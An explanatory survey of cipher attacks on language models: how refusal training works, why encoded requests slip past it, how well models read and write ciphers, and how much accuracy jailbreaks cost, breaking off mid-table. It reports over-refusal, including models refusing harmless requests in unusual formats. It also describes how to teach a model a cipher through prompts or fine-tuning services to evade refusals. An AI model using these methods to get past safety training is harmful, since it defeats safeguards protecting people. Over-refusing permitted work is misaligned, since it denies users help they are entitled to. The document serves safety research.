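# Cipher attacks on language models: the capability they require and whether models can be trained to refuse them

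## What a cipher attack is and why safety training can miss it

A cipher attack is an attempt to get harmful help from a large language model by writing the request, the reply or both in an encoding, such as a simple letter substitution. It is one kind of jailbreak, the general name for attempts to get past a model's safety training. Developers train the models behind chat assistants to decline harmful requests, mainly using examples in plaintext, the ordinary readable version of a text. The model may therefore be able to read an encoded request that is unlike the examples that taught it to refuse.

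The attack also requires a model that can read the encoding. A model that reads it badly is of little use to the attacker, so cipher attacks mostly affect capable models.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

During pretraining, developers train a language model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of writing. The model acquires what *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) calls "broad linguistic competence and world knowledge", but nothing at this stage teaches it to be an assistant. Developers teach it that through instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, in which they train it further on instructions paired with good responses. Preference fine-tuning usually follows, in which they compare possible responses to the same prompt and adjust the model towards the better ones.

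Safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers often mix it into supervised fine-tuning and preference fine-tuning instead of giving it a separate stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. In preference fine-tuning, the refusal is the preferred reply and an answer is the rejected one. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes two sources for the preferred reply. The model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. The developers got better results by instructing the model to write its own refusals and pairing those with its ordinary responses.

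Safety data makes up a small share of training data. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published the complete training data for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Pretraining covered up to 5.9 trillion tokens. In the supervised set for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, roughly 90,000 of about 2.27 million examples (4%) came from safety collections. In the preference set, about 12,000 of 200,000 prompts were safety prompts.

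That small share has a large effect on plaintext requests. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the published Olmo 3 checkpoints on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests, using another model to judge the answers. The judge rated 39.0% of the base model's answers unsafe. For the Instruct version, the figure was 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, then rose during preference training and finished at 3.9%. For the finished reasoning version, it was 7.6%. The other 61% of the base model's answers were presumably in large part failures to help rather than refusals, since base models seldom refuse anything, as *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports for several model families.

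A model trained on refusal examples can learn to rely heavily on how a request is worded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) write in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that OpenAI previously trained models to either comply fully or refuse outright, depending on the intent the prompt suggested. They gave o3, a model trained this way, two prompts asking for the same technical information. It fully answered the neutrally worded one and refused the one that sounded more suspicious. For GPT-5, they focused training on the output instead of the prompt. The reward was helpfulness multiplied by safety, each scored from 0 to 1, so an unsafe answer earned nothing however helpful it was.

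Trained refusal is still improving, but developers no longer rely on it alone. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in an internal set of jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company also uses classifiers and later detection. This section focuses on trained refusal and what happens to it when a cipher completely hides a request's wording.

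### Encodings and ciphers

An encoding is a rule for rewriting text so that anyone who knows the rule can recover the original. Examples include Morse code and Base64, which represents computer data using 64 printable characters and is common on the web. A cipher is an encoding meant to hide the meaning from anyone who lacks the rule or its key. Language model researchers use the two words loosely, and "cipher attack" covers both.

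A substitution cipher replaces each letter with another according to a fixed table. A shift cipher is the simplest case: every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet, and letters that run off the end start again at A. With the letters numbered from 0 to 25, a shift of *k* turns the letter *x* into (*x* + *k*) mod 26, and subtracting *k* reverses it. Under a shift of 13,

> What is the capital of France?

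becomes

> Jung vf gur pncvgny bs Senapr?

Applying a shift of 13 twice restores the plaintext, because 13 is half of 26. Only 25 shifts change the text, but there are 26! possible substitution tables, or about 4 × 10²⁶. A model's pretraining data may well contain many examples of the shift of 13, because people use it online to hide puzzle answers and plot spoilers. The data will contain few, if any, examples of a given random table.

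A patient person could break either cipher by hand, but both are useful in an attack because they keep familiar words out of the request's text.

### What the model has to do

To be useful to someone who writes in a cipher and wants the reply in it, a model must do four things:

1. grasp the rule, from a description, from examples or from having met it in training;
2. decode the request, here into "What is the capital of France?";
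3. work out the answer, Paris;
4. encode the reply, here as "Cnevf".

A model doesn't have to write out these steps one after another, and an outside observer often can't tell whether it goes through a plaintext version. If only the request is in cipher, the model doesn't have to encode its reply. If only the reply is in cipher, the model sees the request in plaintext, so its safety training can work on ordinary words.

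An attempt can end in four ways. The model may fail to understand the message and either say so or answer a different question. It may understand but return a garbled reply. For example, one wrong letter turns "Cnevf" ("Paris") into "Cnexf", which decodes to "Parks". It may refuse. Or it may return a usable answer, which is the only outcome that counts as a success for the attacker. A reader can guess the correction when the answer is a capital city, but a long technical answer with an error every few words is much harder to correct. An answer can also decode perfectly and still be wrong.

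A model that cannot read an encoded request can appear to be refusing it for safety. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sent harmful and harmless requests to Mistral-7B in an unusual Unicode alphabet, and the model refused all of them. Judged on the harmful requests alone, it would have seemed perfectly safe, but a separate check showed that it could not read the alphabet at all. The researchers class the result as a decoding failure.

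### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

The standard explanation of why encoded requests get through comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model gains many abilities that safety training never touches. As a result, the model can read and follow instructions in some kinds of input to which its habit of refusing does not carry over. Wei et al. call this mismatched generalization.

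Wei and colleagues' clearest case was Base64. Large models seem to learn it in pretraining well enough to follow instructions written in it, while safety training probably contains few or no requests in that form. The model then carries out the request, as it does most instructions. Wei and colleagues describe their confirmation of this as indirect, because the models belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic and the training data was secret.

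They set this against a different failure, competing objectives, in which the model reads the request in plain language and its training pulls in two directions. Developers reward a chat model for following instructions as well as for being safe, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying some harmless-looking instruction about the reply. The conflict is built into the arithmetic of training. The objective behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, had roughly the form

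> reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text),

where β and γ set the weight of the last two terms. A model optimised for this sum is always trading some safety reward against staying close to what it was. Wei and colleagues had better evidence for this mechanism than for the other, since they could change the conflicting instruction and watch the effect. With one such instruction GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 25% of their 32 test requests; when they inverted the instruction, it gave none.

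The two failures may need different fixes. Adding refusal examples in the missing encodings might close a gap in coverage, at least for those encodings. More data would not remove a conflict between objectives, because the conflict comes from the training objective itself. Real attacks may also involve both failures. For example, if a prompt tells the model to reply only in cipher, a plaintext refusal would break that instruction.

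### Capability as a precondition

If mismatched generalization is the right account, a cipher attack can work only on a model that has the ability the cipher requires. Wei and colleagues saw this in the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the requests were in Base64, they could not class 91% of its responses as either answers or refusals, and 3% were harmful answers, the same share as with no attack. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests, and none of its responses were unclear. The more capable model, which had also had more safety training, was therefore more vulnerable. They concluded that scale alone would not remove the problem and could make it worse, and they guessed that a future GPT-5 might read text with each letter shifted by 13 places, which GPT-4 could not do reliably.

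Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, made the same comparison within one model. At first Llama-3-8B could not use their encoding. It scored zero on encoded tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic, and gave no harmful answers. After they trained it on encoded text with only harmless content, its scores on all three tests came within about three points of its plaintext scores. But its refusals largely did not carry over to the encoding, and the rate of harmful answers rose to 40.3% on encoded requests while staying at 1.7% on plaintext ones.

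One of their results fits the account less well. In further runs, they corrupted the encoded text at random. With most kinds of corruption, test scores and harmful answers collapsed together, as the account predicts. With one kind, the scores fell to almost nothing, but the model still gave answers judged harmful to 36% of requests. A likely reason is that a model can produce something unsafe on the topic if it understands the gist of a garbled request, whereas it needs every number to solve an arithmetic problem. The precondition therefore applies strictly to usable answers, but less strictly to answers that an evaluation counts as harmful.

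An attacker can also teach the model the encoding, and the method matters. One way is to put a description or a few examples in the prompt. This does not change the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so the attack depends on what the model already knows or can learn from the prompt. Li and colleagues found that this method raised the rate of harmful answers from 2.3% to 43.0% for Gemini 3 Flash and from zero to 12.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet.

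The other route is a fine-tuning service, which lets customers continue training a provider's model on their own examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it can teach the model to read a cipher it couldn't read before. GPT-4.1 mini scored zero on the encoded tests before Li and colleagues trained it through OpenAI's service, and between 53% and 90% afterwards. The trained model gave harmful answers to 74.3% of encoded requests. Its rate of harmful answers to plaintext requests also rose, from zero to 13.3%, so encoding doesn't explain the whole increase. The training set included some harmful examples. Fine-tuning also gives the provider training examples to inspect, which a single prompt does not.

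### Attack success rate and over-refusal

Percentages like these are attack success rates, the share of harmful requests that an evaluation counts as answered. The rate therefore depends on what the evaluation counts as an answer. If an evaluator sends 100 encoded requests and gets 40 replies that show no understanding, 20 garbled ones, 25 refusals and 15 usable answers, the attack succeeded 15% of the time, but an evaluation that treats everything except a refusal as a success will report 75%.

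Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on testing models for harmful output and found that 14 of them searched for refusal phrases, a method that counts any reply without one as a successful attack. They then ran eight evaluators from this literature on identical outputs. For one attack on two models, the evaluators reported success rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator had found 4.2% and 5.0%. The evaluators also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Those replies were in plaintext. The phrase search fails on replies in cipher, because "I'm sorry" under a shift of 13 reads "V'z fbeel", and an evaluator that does not decode it will score a refusal as a success.

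Wei and colleagues avoided that problem by labelling every output by hand, but they checked only whether a reply was on topic, not whether it was accurate. Their rates measure how often refusal failed, which is an upper bound on how often an attacker got something that worked. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) adds that two success rates can be compared only if complying with the requests would amount to the harm that the evaluation is meant to measure.

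A model can achieve a low attack success rate by refusing everything, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, should be measured too. Over-refusal is a side effect of safety training, since a model can learn to react to features that harmful and harmless requests share, as *Blind Refusal* (2026) notes. *How I Aligned Your Model* found that the same instruction tuning that lowered attack success also raised over-refusal. The trade-off need not be large on ordinary text. Anthropic reports very low over-refusal for its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models on prompts touching its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias.

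Refusal training is harder for unusual formats because the model may also learn to refuse harmless requests in them. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3, one of the models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2023, to refuse harmful role play. Every role-play attack on it failed, but it also refused a harmless request in the same role-play form. A model would make the same mistake if it refused to name the capital of France because the question was written in a shift cipher.

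## How well models read and write ciphers

In 2023, GPT-4 could decode the three letter-shift ciphers most common online and almost no others. A year later, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering could decode a rare shift about as well as a common one, as long as the hidden text was ordinary English. As of 2026, leading models recover text from Base64 almost perfectly. Writing a long reply in an unfamiliar cipher without a mistake is harder, and researchers have published little on how well the newest models do it.

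The tests behind these findings used harmless text and measured only reading and writing, not how well a model reasons in cipher. Their scores are hard to compare because researchers vary the length of the text, whether they tell the model the cipher's rule, and how much intermediate work they ask it to write out.

### Why working with letters is hard

Before a language model receives text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens from a fixed list, and each token reaches the model as a single unit. If "capital" is one token, the model does not see its seven letters directly. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) explains that the model has to infer them from patterns in its training text. To encode a sentence, the model must recall the letters inside each token and replace them one by one. To decode, it must replace the letters and then join the results into words.

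A tokenizer's vocabulary is built around common strings, so it usually cuts ciphertext such as "pncvgny" into short, irregular pieces. Hou and colleagues used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict how often each letter occurred in a piece of text. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the activations held more information about the letters of normal words than about those of random strings, which ciphertext resembles.

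Models do learn to spell, however. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token, and both got more than 99% right. Tokenization therefore makes working with letters harder but not impossible. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained some small models on tokens and others on bytes, which in English text are mostly single characters. At 3 billion parameters, the token model scored 80.8% on a test of manipulating words, and the byte model scored 99.9%. Tokenization may not account for the whole difference, because the byte models also did more computation on the same text and had a different training recipe.

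The other obstacle is that developers train a model to predict likely text, while the correct plaintext may be unlikely. McCoy and colleagues explained the problem with Bayes' rule. For a given ciphertext (the text in cipher), the probability of each candidate plaintext is

> P(plaintext | ciphertext) ∝ P(ciphertext | plaintext) × P(plaintext).

The first factor on the right measures how well the candidate fits the ciphertext under the rule. The second measures how likely the candidate is as text. When the rule is known, only one plaintext fits, so the first factor is zero for all the others and the second should make no difference. But a model estimates the fit imperfectly, so it gives several candidates some probability and can output the most natural wording instead of the correct one. When the correct plaintext was "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?", GPT-4 ended the sentence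 with "own".

### Shift ciphers from GPT-4 to o1

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on all 25 shifts of the Caesar cipher. They encoded 100 sentences from a news service at each shift, told the model the shift, showed it an example and asked for the plaintext. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences at a shift of 1, 76% at a shift of 3 and about half at a shift of 13, but below 3% at every other shift. GPT-3.5 decoded 21% at a shift of 13 and 0% at all others.

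GPT-4 could undo shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but it undid a shift of 2 for only 2% of sentences, although a person who can undo shifts of 1 and 3 can also undo a shift of 2. The three shifts it could undo were the most common ones in a large collection of web text. A shift of 13 is used to hide spoilers, and explanations of ciphers often use a shift of 1, the simplest case, or a shift of 3, which Julius Caesar used. GPT-4 had apparently learned these shifts from examples without learning a method it could apply to the others.

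The wording of the plaintext also mattered. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences but only 13% of sentences that the researchers had filled with improbable words and then shuffled. At shifts it could not read, its answers were sometimes unrelated to the input. For example, when it was given a sentence about a university professor at a shift of 10, it returned the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

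GPT-4 was worse at writing the cipher than at reading it. With ordinary sentences and a shift of 13, it encoded 21% correctly and decoded 51%. A likely reason is that a bias towards ordinary English helps only with decoding, where the correct output is usually ordinary English. An attacker who wants the reply in cipher therefore depends on the model's weaker skill.

These tests asked for the answer straight away. A model often does better with chain-of-thought prompting, which tells it to write out intermediate steps first. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, studied how much this helps with shift ciphers, and why. They used seven-letter strings of exactly two tokens each, so that tokenization would not distort the comparison, and sorted them into five groups, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such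 as "xcbrouw". They had GPT-4 try to decode 100 strings from each group at each of the 25 shifts. Without intermediate steps, it scored zero at most shifts. When it wrote out each decoded letter before giving the whole string, its accuracy averaged 32%.

The design let the researchers separate three influences on accuracy:

- **The probability of the answer.** At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most likely strings and 26% of the least likely.
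- **Memorization.** Accuracy jumped at a shift of 13, the most common one in web text, even though no other shift takes more steps to undo.
- **The number of steps.** A shift of *k* can be undone by moving *k* places back or 26 − *k* places forward, so the shorter route takes min(*k*, 26 − *k*) steps. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12 and recovered towards 25, as it would if every step carried some risk of error.

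Each of these factors had a statistically significant effect in a regression that included them all. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B showed similar trends.

GPT-4 also guessed. At a shift of 4, it wrote out at least one wrong letter but still gave the right word for 34 of the 100 most likely strings and for one of the nonsense strings. Guessing helps a model decode a request in everyday English, but it makes errors more likely in a serial number or an unusual name.

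GPT-4 solved the same problem almost perfectly when Prabhakar and colleagues replaced the letters with numbers, so the arithmetic did not seem to be the difficulty. The model also needed to write the letters down. When the researchers told it to work out each letter silently and print an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell back to roughly what it had been without any steps.

OpenAI trained o1 to produce a chain of thought without being prompted to. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the 2023 tests on an early version, o1-preview. It decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. On likely sentences, it did about as well at the rare shift of 12 as at 13, although it used far more tokens at 12. On less likely sentences, the rare shift was still harder. The finding that a leading model could read only three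 shifts was therefore out of date after a year, but the bias towards likely text remained in a weaker form.

### Familiar encodings, stated rules and unknown rules

Models can read an encoding that was common in pretraining, such as Base64, without a general ability to follow rules. They need that ability to apply a new rule, such as a random substitution table given in the prompt. GPT-4, answering directly, could decode text shifted by a familiar number of letters but failed when the same instruction gave a different number. o1-preview did much better on both kinds of task. Defenders can list the familiar encodings and test each one, but they cannot list every rule that a user might state.

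Working out an unstated rule is harder still. Li, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *CipherBank* with 262 invented texts of the kind people might want to keep private, such as identity and financial details. They encrypted each text with each of nine ciphers, giving 2,358 problems. The prompt showed three pairs of plaintext and ciphertext, from which the model had to infer the rule and any key before decoding a new text. An answer counted as correct only if every character matched.

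The best of the 18 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 45.1% of the problems. o1 solved 40.6%, DeepSeek-R1 25.9%, the better of two GPT-4o versions 8.8%, and Llama 3.1 70B 0.4%. Scores varied widely between ciphers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet decoded 83% of the texts when each letter was shifted by 13 places, but only 2% when a keyword changed the shift from letter to letter. o1 scored highest on the keyword cipher, at 7%.

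Models failed some of these tests because they didn't work out which cipher was used. When Li, Pei and colleagues named the cipher in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1's score rose by 31.8 points and o1-mini's by 14.5, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by only 5.3. An attacker can also describe the cipher alongside an encoded request, so the main *CipherBank* scores probably understate how well these reasoning models would read such a request.

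The researchers also noticed models replacing words with synonyms, which no letter-by-letter method would produce. To test how far the models relied on context, they added noise to the 40 most predictable texts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell from 59.2% to 25.1%, and o1-mini's from 24.3% to 5.8%. McCoy and colleagues had found the same dependence on likely text with shift ciphers.

Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested in *ICL CIPHERS* whether a model can learn a new substitution from examples in its prompt. They replaced whole tokens instead of letters, which removed the spelling problem. One version used a fixed table, in which every "school" might become "apple", so a model could in principle learn the substitution. In the other, each occurrence of "school" got a new random substitute, so there was nothing to learn. The models did ordinary tasks on the altered text, such as judging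 whether a product review was positive. If a model did better with the fixed table, it had learned something about the substitution.

Most models scored slightly higher under the fixed table than under random replacement. With 20 examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the fixed table and 64.7% under random replacement. With 50 examples, the gap grew from 7.6 points to 10.1. The gap was only a point or two on some other tasks, and zero or slightly negative in a few cases. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 did better overall but showed no larger gap, which is some evidence against the idea that size alone improves this kind of learning.

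However, the experiment measured partial learning rather than decoding, because many tokens stayed unchanged and a model can judge the tone of a review without recovering every word. Fang and colleagues also did not test the leading commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash, which Li, Sovrano and colleagues taught an encoding through the prompt alone, probably learns more than the models in the experiment.

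Breaking a cipher is harder without examples or the rule. *Rashid* (2026) gave a model text in a random letter substitution without telling it the table or the original language, and the model failed even when told to decipher the text first. For Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French, it consistently guessed that the original was English. This is weak evidence about cipher attacks, because an attacker has no reason to keep the table from the model.

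### Results from 2026

Models now decode familiar encodings with few errors. In a control test for *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (2026), Claude, GPT and Gemini models each recovered at least 86 of 87 messages in Base64 and at least 53 of 56 in hexadecimal.

Models do less well on longer letter-by-letter work. *SubTokenTest* includes tasks in which the model converts text to or from Morse code or a shift cipher, with the rule stated in the prompt. Hou and colleagues checked whether each answer matched the correct text exactly and measured how similar the two were. To calculate similarity, they divided the number of single-character edits needed to correct the answer by the length of the longer text, then subtracted the result from 1.

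| Model | Exact match | Average similarity | Average tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 0.50 | 554 |
| o4-mini, low reasoning budget | 14% | 0.84 | 3,404 |
| o4-mini, high reasoning budget | 38% | 0.88 | 24,118 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43% | 0.96 | 14,971 |
| GPT-5 | 40% | 0.96 | 10,103 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0% | 0.09 | 18,645 |

GPT-5's answers needed only about four corrections per hundred characters on average, but most contained at least one error. GPT-4 got nearly as many answers exactly right, but its wrong answers were much further from correct. The small Qwen model could hardly do the tasks, however much it wrote, so an attacker would gain little from using these ciphers on it.

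Even GPT-5, which dates from 2025, is more than one generation behind the strongest models of late 2026. The scores of GPT-4, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet help show what makes ciphers hard, but they are out of date as estimates of what an attacker can use today. A current model may be able to follow a stated cipher even where models from 2023 to 2025 scored low.

### How letter errors add up

A model can encode nearly every letter correctly and still rarely produce a long text without an error. If it encodes each letter correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, a reply of *n* letters is error-free with probability *pⁿ*. The figures below apply this formula to a reply of 400 letters, or roughly 80 words. They are calculations that assume independent errors, not measurements of any model.

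| Accuracy per letter | Expected wrong letters | Chance of a flawless reply |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | about 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.4 | about 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.04 | about 96% |

Raising per-letter accuracy by less than one percentage point takes the model from almost never writing a flawless reply to almost always writing one. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore make a cipher suddenly usable, at least for text that has to be perfect.

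A model's errors on different characters are not independent. In *CipherBank*, o1 solved 47.6% of problems with short texts, averaging 70 characters, and 34.4% of those with long texts, averaging 182. If every character had carried the same independent risk of error, o1 would have solved only about 15% of the problems with long texts. It read some of the nine ciphers well and others hardly at all, so many of its failures probably came from not finding the cipher's rule, which ruins short and long texts alike. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell only slightly with length, from 48.7% to 47.9%.

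How much an error matters also depends on the text. McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to encode "In a word, governance has been frustrating daily" with a shift of 13. Its output decodes to "In a word, govance has been frustring dayly". A reader can correct all three wrong words because English spelling and grammar contain more information than the reader needs. Four wrong letters in an 80-word explanation would usually be no harder to correct.

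Errors do more damage in computer code, where one wrong letter in a variable name can stop a program from running. Errors in exact quantities are worse because they may go unnoticed. If "bake for 25 minutes" becomes "bake for 75 minutes", the sentence still reads as good English, with no sign that a digit is wrong. Ordinary shift ciphers leave digits unchanged, but some encodings alter them, and *CipherBank* reports lower scores when numbers are enciphered along with letters.

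Mistakes in reading can be just as hard to notice. GPT-4 decoded a sentence saying that people's names "were chanted for security reasons" as saying they "were changed", which is wrong but makes more sense than the original. A model that misreads a request in this way may fluently answer a slightly different question, with no garbled letters to show the user that it made a mistake.

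## How much answer quality a cipher costs, and why stronger models lose less

Models often answer encoded requests less accurately than the same requests in plaintext. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax and measure it as a share of the model's normal accuracy. When Anthropic researchers tested a set of attacks in 2026, most of them ciphers, their smallest model lost about a third of its accuracy on average and their strongest lost about 8%. The loss was much larger in an early test of long tasks that the model was supposed to carry out entirely in cipher.

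### How researchers measure the loss

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a report that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. GPT-4 did respond, but most of its full answers were empty or incoherent. The researchers suspected that attacks that get past a model's safety training also make the model less capable.

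A poor answer to a harmful request might come from reluctance or from inability, so Souly and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on questions it had no reason to refuse. They applied 37 attacks to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals of harmful requests tended to lower GPT-4o's scores. The same pattern appeared when they sent harmful requests to Dolphin, a model whose developers had trained it to stop refusing. They singled out unusual encodings as seeming to make answers worse, but they based this only on reading the answers and gave no separate figure for encodings.

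Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss its name and a formula:

> jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − accuracy among answered questions) / baseline accuracy

Baseline accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right when nothing makes it refuse them. Suppose that share is 80%. Under an attack, the model answers 600 of 1,000 questions, and 360 of those 600 answers are right, which is 60%. The tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%.

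The formula for the tax excludes the 400 unanswered questions, so the tax measures only how good the answers are. An attack with a low tax may still fail most of the time, which would show up in the attack success rate. The tax can also be too low if the model mostly answers the easier questions and refuses the harder ones.

To use the formula, a researcher needs questions with known answers and a version of the model that doesn't refuse them. Both are usually unavailable for harmful requests, because judging whether dangerous instructions would work takes an expert and developers rarely release their models without safety training. Nikolić and colleagues solved both problems by making models refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology. They could then attack each model, mark its answers and compare them with the original model's answers.

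They produced the refusals in three ways. The simplest was an instruction not to answer questions on the topic, which made Llama 3.1 70B refuse more than 99% of school-level maths problems. They also fine-tuned models on questions paired with refusals. Third, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which already had safety training, they reworded maths problems to mention things such as bombs while keeping the numbers and logic the same, and the model refused 93% of them.

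Rewording the problems might have made them harder, so the researchers also wrote harmless versions about unicorns and magic potions, and kept a problem only if the model could solve its harmless version. They also checked that the artificial refusals had not damaged the models. When they told Llama 3.1 70B to ignore the instruction against answering, its accuracy returned to normal.

### Results from attacks without ciphers

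The tax was close to zero when Nikolić and colleagues countered the instruction to refuse, fine-tuned the refusals away or filled the prompt with examples of compliance. It reached 92% on mathematics for an attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku lost up to 26% on the reworded maths problems, even though some attacks got it to answer more than 99% of them. An attack's success rate therefore gave little indication of how good the answers would be.

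The researchers ran most of the attacks on Llama 3.1 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and most of those attacks reduced accuracy by a similarly large share at all three sizes. Harder problems did not consistently increase the loss either. Under the rewriting attack, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 80% of its accuracy on the hardest competition problems and an even larger share on school-level ones.

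None of the eight attacks was a cipher. The closest was translating the request into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili, which, like a cipher, the model has to understand before it can answer. But models are trained on far more text in these languages than in an invented alphabet, and they don't have to read it letter by letter.

A cipher preserves every detail of the question, so a stronger model can recover all of it, whereas rewriting a prompt may lose or distort details that no model can recover. This difference may explain why later results on model strength came out differently. Nikolić and colleagues tried to prevent such changes by telling the rewriting model to leave the question itself alone, but it could still surround the question with a distracting story.

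### Reading a cipher and reasoning in it

A model may be able to translate a cipher but not reason in it. Guo, Sleight and Roger (2026), in *All Code, No Thought*, tested this with 28 ciphers and up to 10 models. They prompted and fine-tuned models to write their reasoning in each cipher while solving maths problems, and also checked whether the models could translate the cipher into English.

Accuracy could fall significantly even when the model translated the cipher correctly. Leading models reasoned well in widely known ciphers, such as a shift of 13, but struggled in less familiar ones. More fine-tuning data improved their accuracy only slowly.

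That loss seems to come from having to reason in the cipher, since failure to read it cannot explain the loss. Written reasoning probably helps a model because it can build each step on the previous one. If the steps are in an unfamiliar cipher, the model has to spell them out correctly while solving the problem, then read its own ciphertext to continue.

The model avoids this extra work when only the request is in cipher, because it can reason in ordinary English. Guo and colleagues therefore tested a harder task than many cipher attacks involve. Their results matter most when the attacker needs the whole exchange to stay unreadable.

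Guo and colleagues also found that models reasoned better in ciphers that were more common in pretraining data. Stronger models might therefore do better with a cipher simply because they have seen more of it.

### Twenty-eight attacks on five Claude models

The main evidence on ciphers and model strength comes from Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested 28 attacks, 19 of which used ciphers. Some came from published research, but most came from people who had tried to break the safeguards on working products, including participants in Anthropic's bug bounty programme and government testers. The nine attacks without ciphers used methods such as role play and misleading instructions.

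The researchers applied each attack to five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology:

- **WMDP Bio** tests biological knowledge.
- **ProtocolQA** asks about laboratory procedures.
- **VCT Text** contains the text-only questions from a test of practical virology.
- **CloningScenarios** describes long, multi-step tasks in molecular biology.
- **GPQA Diamond** contains difficult graduate-level science questions.

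The experiments used five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 ran both normally and at maximum thinking effort, which lets it reason at length before it replies.

Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score for each combination of model, attack and benchmark. They did the same for the baseline. Using a single fixed wording could have overstated the loss, because an attacker would also look for the wording that worked best.

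The table shows their published scores averaged across the five benchmarks. The fourth column gives the loss in percentage points, and the last gives it as a share of the model's normal accuracy.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
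| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

The share of normal accuracy lost fell at every step, from 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 to 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking. In absolute terms, the loss fell from 20.4 points to 7.1. The two measures differ because the share depends on the model's normal accuracy. Falls from 90% to 80% and from 20% to 10% are both ten points, but the first is a ninth of the model's normal accuracy and the second is half.

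The share lost is close to Nikolić and colleagues' jailbreak tax but not identical, because Zhu and colleagues divided the number of correct answers by the number of questions in the whole benchmark, including any the model didn't answer. If a model refused a harmless question because the prompt looked like an attack, the refusal counted as lost accuracy. Some of Haiku 4.5's loss could therefore be over-refusal.

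The averages also cover all 28 attacks, not only ciphers. The loss from role play and misleading instructions dropped sharply between Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4, then stayed in single digits, while the loss from complex ciphers fell more gradually. For the stronger models, the average therefore probably understates the loss from complex ciphers. These models lost almost nothing to simple encodings such as Base64 and Morse code, but a handful of elaborate ciphers remained difficult for every model.

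### Tasks on which the loss remains

Zhu and colleagues found that models tended to lose more accuracy on questions that required reasoning than on questions that mainly required knowledge. They measured how much reasoning a benchmark required by comparing the model's plaintext score when it answered immediately with its best score when it could reason first. Reasoning added about one point on WMDP Bio and 25 on GPQA Diamond. Under the attacks, models lost an average of 12.0% of their normal accuracy on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

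The pattern is less consistent on the other three benchmarks. The losses in the table below are calculated from the published scores, and the added-length column gives the number of tokens the median attack added to the prompt.

| Benchmark | Points gained by reasoning | Tokens added | Share lost, Haiku 4.5 | Share lost, Opus 4.6 | Share lost, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
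| WMDP Bio | 1.1 | 1,326 | 33% | 6% | 2% |
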